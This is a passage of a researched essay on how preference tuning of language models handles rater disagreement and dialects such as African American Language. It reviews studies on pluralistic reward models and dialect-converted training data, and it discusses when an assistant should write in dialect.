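Adding new raters changes the default more directly, but adding only a few has little effect when developers pool everyone's choices. In the wine-stain example, dialect speakers made up 20% of the raters, and the tuned model wrote in dialect about 2 times in 100. If they made up 30%, it would do so about 12 times in 100. The new raters might also choose standard English, as the students who rated Finch and colleagues' chatbots did.

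Raters cost money, so developers have to decide whose judgments to buy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that buying the feedback with the highest average benefit can leave a group's needs unmet, even when the budget could have met everyone's needs. Giving extra weight to some people's benefit can fix this, but someone has to choose the weights.

Galatolo and Beloucif have a method for getting more out of a small labeling budget. They collect about 500 choices from the people they want to serve, train a simple classifier to predict those choices from a model's activations, and use it to label 50,000 more pairs. On one standard dataset, the classifier was right 57% to 62% of the time, close to the rate of about 63% at which human raters agreed with each other. Models tuned on the classifier's labels consistently beat models tuned directly on the 500 choices.

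This method could make preference data affordable for small communities. But the training experiments used standard datasets, and another language model judged the results. Galatolo and Beloucif argue that tuned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream, so the method still needs a trial with such people as judges.

### Keeping the disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what developers lose when they keep only the majority's judgment of an answer. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany about $6,000 in total, or 22 cents a rating, to judge answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five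 qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale.

The raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity among raters of the same gender, race or political leaning was between 0.33 and 0.44.

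Ali and colleagues then tuned seven open models on each group's ratings separately, using equal numbers of ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3 percentage points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on White participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on Black participants' ratings.

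GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard, while Black and White participants had judged the same answers by different standards, so its judgments don't show that Black raters make a model less sensitive. Black users might well find the model tuned on Black participants' ratings the more emotionally aware of the two, but the researchers didn't ask any Black users to compare them.

The best-known result comes from comparing five ways to handle disagreement:

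| Ratings used for tuning | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, so developers shouldn't discard it as noise, and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

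The table supports a narrower conclusion, that most of the advantage over majority voting may come from preserving how strongly people felt. Averaging, like majority voting, reduces each answer to a single rating and erases any record of who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The researchers also found that a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale did, which is consistent with this. The amount of data may matter as well. If raters disagreed about 85% of 1,761 answers, requiring full agreement left only about 260.

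Lower toxicity is also a poor measure of exclusion. A model can become less toxic by avoiding the subject of gay people, or by answering everyone in the same courteous standard English. The study's definition of toxicity covers rudeness, threats and attacks on groups, and none of its prompts tested dialect. To measure exclusion, researchers could show the tuned models' answers to the raters who were outvoted and ask whether those answers suited them better.

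Developers may not need to train on disagreement between annotators. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied models that predict how five people will split over the severity of a cyberbullying comment. Ordinary models were overconfident, and correcting this after training achieved most of the gain that training on the full split would have. But the correction was based on the splits, so a developer who had stored only majority verdicts couldn't have made it.

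### Reward models for more than one group

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated ratings and found that people often split into clusters or opposite camps, a division that a single score can't represent.

One response is to give each answer a range of scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as the idea behind distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. A developer could then steer away from answers that some people strongly dislike, even if their average score is high. But choices between pairs don't reveal the range. If the scores follow a bell curve, a split of 69 to 31 fits an average gap of 0.5 with a spread of 1 and an average gap of 5 with a spread of 10 equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) avoids this problem by also collecting rough quality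 labels, which means more work for raters.

Another option is a small set of reward models whose scores split in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, about 60% of the models should score it higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that such sets matched raters' splits better than the best possible single reward. They need no record of anyone's race or gender. However, they don't identify who prefers which answer, so a dialect speaker could still get an answer meant for someone else.

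Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, went further and changed the assistant's training objective. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it tunes the assistant, at every step, for whichever group is currently worst off.

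They showed the need for this with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times the size of the second, it predicted only 42%, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the smaller group's standard, an assistant tuned with that reward model beat the untuned one in 45% of comparisons. The worst-off-group method raised this to 60% without any loss to the larger group.

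An improvement like this, without a loss to either group, is unlikely with dialect. In the paper's smaller experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and hardly cared about length, while the other wanted short ones and hardly cared about cheerfulness. A short, cheerful review satisfies both groups, but a reply in two dialects at once would sound rather odd.

Suppose that a reply in standard English is worth 10 to most users and 5 to dialect speakers, who are 20% of the total. A dialect reply is worth 6 to most users and 9 to dialect speakers. (These numbers are invented.) An assistant that can't tell who is asking does best on average by always using standard English. To do the best it can for the worst-off group, it has to use dialect in 62.5% of its replies to everyone:

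| What the assistant does | Value to most users | Value to dialect speakers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses standard English | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Uses dialect in 62.5% of replies | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Uses each user's preferred variety | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |

Protecting the minority this way takes as much from each person in the majority as it gives each person in the minority, and the majority is four times as large. The assistant would still use dialect 62.5% of the time if its speakers made up only 1% of users, because the rule doesn't depend on group size. The last row does better than both of the others, but it requires the assistant to know what each user wants.

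The worst-off-group rule also has a technical problem. A reward model's scores are only relative, so adding 100 to all of one group's scores would leave that group's predicted choices unchanged but stop it from ever counting as the worst off. Developers therefore have to put the groups on a common scale, and the choice of scale partly decides which group gets help.

Some groups may also want things that no developer should provide. *Position* (2026) agrees that a single average is a bad target, but argues that developers should first set non-negotiable minimum standards, even though these rule out many preferences people really have. A group that wants insults about its neighbours could then not claim to be the worst off. Minimum standards wouldn't settle disputes about dialect, where neither side wants anything harmful, and could make them worse if developers included "professional language"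 in the standards.

### Dialect versions of existing answers

Preference data in dialect are scarce, so several teams have converted existing data. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 examples from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers into AAL, and tuned Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. They then repeated Hofmann and colleagues' test of which adjectives a model associates with AAL. Tuning hardly changed the overall pattern. Before and after, the model linked AAL with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones.

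This result is less discouraging than it looks. Both the winning and losing answers in the dataset were in AAL, so the pairs did not train the model to prefer one variety to the other. They also contained nothing about whether AAL speakers are lazy. Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that fuller training might have had more effect.

Painter and colleagues built preference pairs whose answers differed only in dialect. They took preferred answers from a public dataset and used grammar rules to convert them into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They then labeled the converted answer as preferred and the original as rejected. Before any preference tuning, they also trained the models on the converted answers as examples.

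Two people familiar with each variety compared answers from the ordinary version of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with answers from the version trained on the examples. Excluding ties, they judged the trained version's answers more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English, where the two judges barely agreed with each other. Most of the dialect features appeared during training on examples, and preference tuning only rearranged them. A developer who wants an assistant that can write in dialect should therefore probably start with the example conversations.

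One kind of preference tuning rewarded the model for including as many listed dialect features as possible. Of the three methods compared, it achieved the highest count according to the software that supplied the reward, but people judged its answers the least dialectal. The list records which features exist in a variety, not how often speakers use them or which ones they use together. Some of the output reads like a caricature. For example, one Northern British answer talks about decisions that "align with me core values", which combines a Yorkshire pronoun with corporate jargon.

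*DialectLLM* (2026) reports a larger gain. Training on generated dialect conversations raised two models' accuracy on its benchmark from 30% to about 90%, above leading commercial models. However, the same system generated both the training conversations and the test, so the models may partly have learned that system's version of each dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* distinguishes datasets by whether the AAL or the standard English was written first, a distinction that applies to all of these projects. Most AAL datasets start with standard English, which is then rewritten by rules, a language model or AAL speakers. Even when speakers do the rewriting, someone else has chosen the subject and situation. The paper's own dataset starts with sentences that AAL speakers wrote for their own purposes and adds standard versions afterward. This avoids the unnatural wording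 that students noticed in the rule-generated texts Mire and colleagues used, but such sentences seldom answer the kinds of questions people ask chatbots.

Developers can't rely on existing reward models to pick out good dialect answers either, because the ones Yang tested didn't consistently score one variety above another.

Changing the prompt is much cheaper than any of these changes to the data. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that prompting models to recognise dialect improved their answers to AAL questions but made their answers to standard English questions slightly worse. Asking the models to answer as an expert teacher helped with both, but more with AAL. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones may have less to gain.

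### Personal and local models

The last row of the invented table requires an assistant that adapts to each user. Nobody can collect enough choices from one person to train a separate reward model, so developers learn a few shared components of taste, such as brevity or warmth, from many people. They then estimate how much weight each user gives each one. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that need only a handful of choices per user.

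The components are less likely to serve people outside the default. If few of the people whose preferences shaped them wanted dialect, there may be no component for it, and then no set of weights will produce it. Personal profiles also raise a privacy concern. Even if an assistant never asks about a user's race, a stored preference for AAL comes close to recording it. Painter and colleagues warn that others could misuse dialect-sensitive models to infer where people come from or which group they belong to.

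Smith and colleagues would rather give communities control. Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit in New Zealand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which Māori speakers recorded more than 300 hours of annotated speech. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and pronunciation tools, and wrote its own rules for protecting the data. Masakhane, a network of over a thousand people in 30 African countries, has produced translation results for about 40 African languages. Communities may also refuse to let outsiders use their data at all, and Smith and colleagues think funders should support that choice.

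Few communities could afford to build their own general assistant to rival ChatGPT, and neither group had to. Iceland's government went to OpenAI instead, and a local company assembled 40 volunteers to train GPT-4 in Icelandic. This brought a small language into a leading product, but it is unclear whether its speakers share in the profits.

National control of models doesn't guarantee much for dialects either. Smith and colleagues point out that states that build their own models may simply replace one dominant variety with another. An Indian model could free Hindi speakers from an American default but impose textbook Hindi on people who speak something else at home. Speakers of African American Language (AAL) have no state or language board to negotiate for them.

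### Should an assistant answer in the user's dialect?

Better data would enable an assistant to use many dialects, but someone would still have to decide when it should. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) notes that understanding a dialect and writing in it are separate tasks when it contrasts chatbots with speech recognition. People disagree about what the assistant should write, but there is little reason to object to its understanding a dialect. One of the Black Americans whom Basoah and colleagues interviewed found it "very disheartening" that software doesn't give AAL the consideration it gives other languages.

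An assistant that always answers in standard English can't caricature anyone's dialect or help outsiders borrow it, and it doesn't need to guess who the user is. But it makes standard English look like the only proper way to write. If it also refuses when a speaker of African American Language (AAL) asks it to write in AAL, that person gets less from the product than a standard English speaker does.

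Automatically mirroring the user has the worst problems of the three policies, though it sounds more respectful. The assistant has to infer the user's variety from a few lines of text, which is a form of profiling even if nobody stores the result. It can produce a caricature even when it guesses correctly, and it will sometimes guess wrong. One of the Indian English answers in *DiaLLM* begins "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating." An Indian user may consider this normal, but a German learner of English who used the same construction by mistake would have the mistake repeated back as though it were a dialect. To tell the two users apart, the assistant would need to know more about both.

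An assistant that answers in dialect on request doesn't have to guess when to use it. A user could ask once, and the assistant could remember the setting. Caricature remains possible, but someone who dislikes the result can turn it off. The other danger is appropriation, because anyone can make the request. An advertising agency could generate copy in AAL without hiring a Black writer. Smith and colleagues also cite Russian misinformation bots that posed as Black people online, and fear that convincing imitations would help outsiders infiltrate and watch a community. Restricting the feature to genuine speakers would require proof of identity, and that intrusion would be much worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

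Critics of a shared standard sometimes understate the case for it. A common variety lets a nurse in Lagos and a pharmacist in Glasgow read the same instructions. Employers, courts and universities expect it in formal writing, so an assistant that drafted a cover letter in dialect without being asked could lose someone a job. Many of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed valued software because it helped them sound professional.

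Smith and colleagues reply that the benefits of standardisation have never been evenly shared, and that it has often brought stigma to speakers of other varieties. They add that software which can translate between varieties weakens the case for making everyone use the same one. They want companies to choose a default jointly with the communities whose language is affected.

The two sides partly have different texts in mind. Wide intelligibility matters for a letter or leaflet that others will read, but much less for a private answer to someone who has just written in AAL and would understand a reply in it. On present evidence, the best policy is therefore for a model to understand every variety, write in standard English by default, and use another variety when asked. This lets each speaker choose, so nobody has to decide for the whole group. It doesn't settle the question of appropriation,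 because when an agency orders pages of AAL text, the people who lose out aren't the ones making the request.
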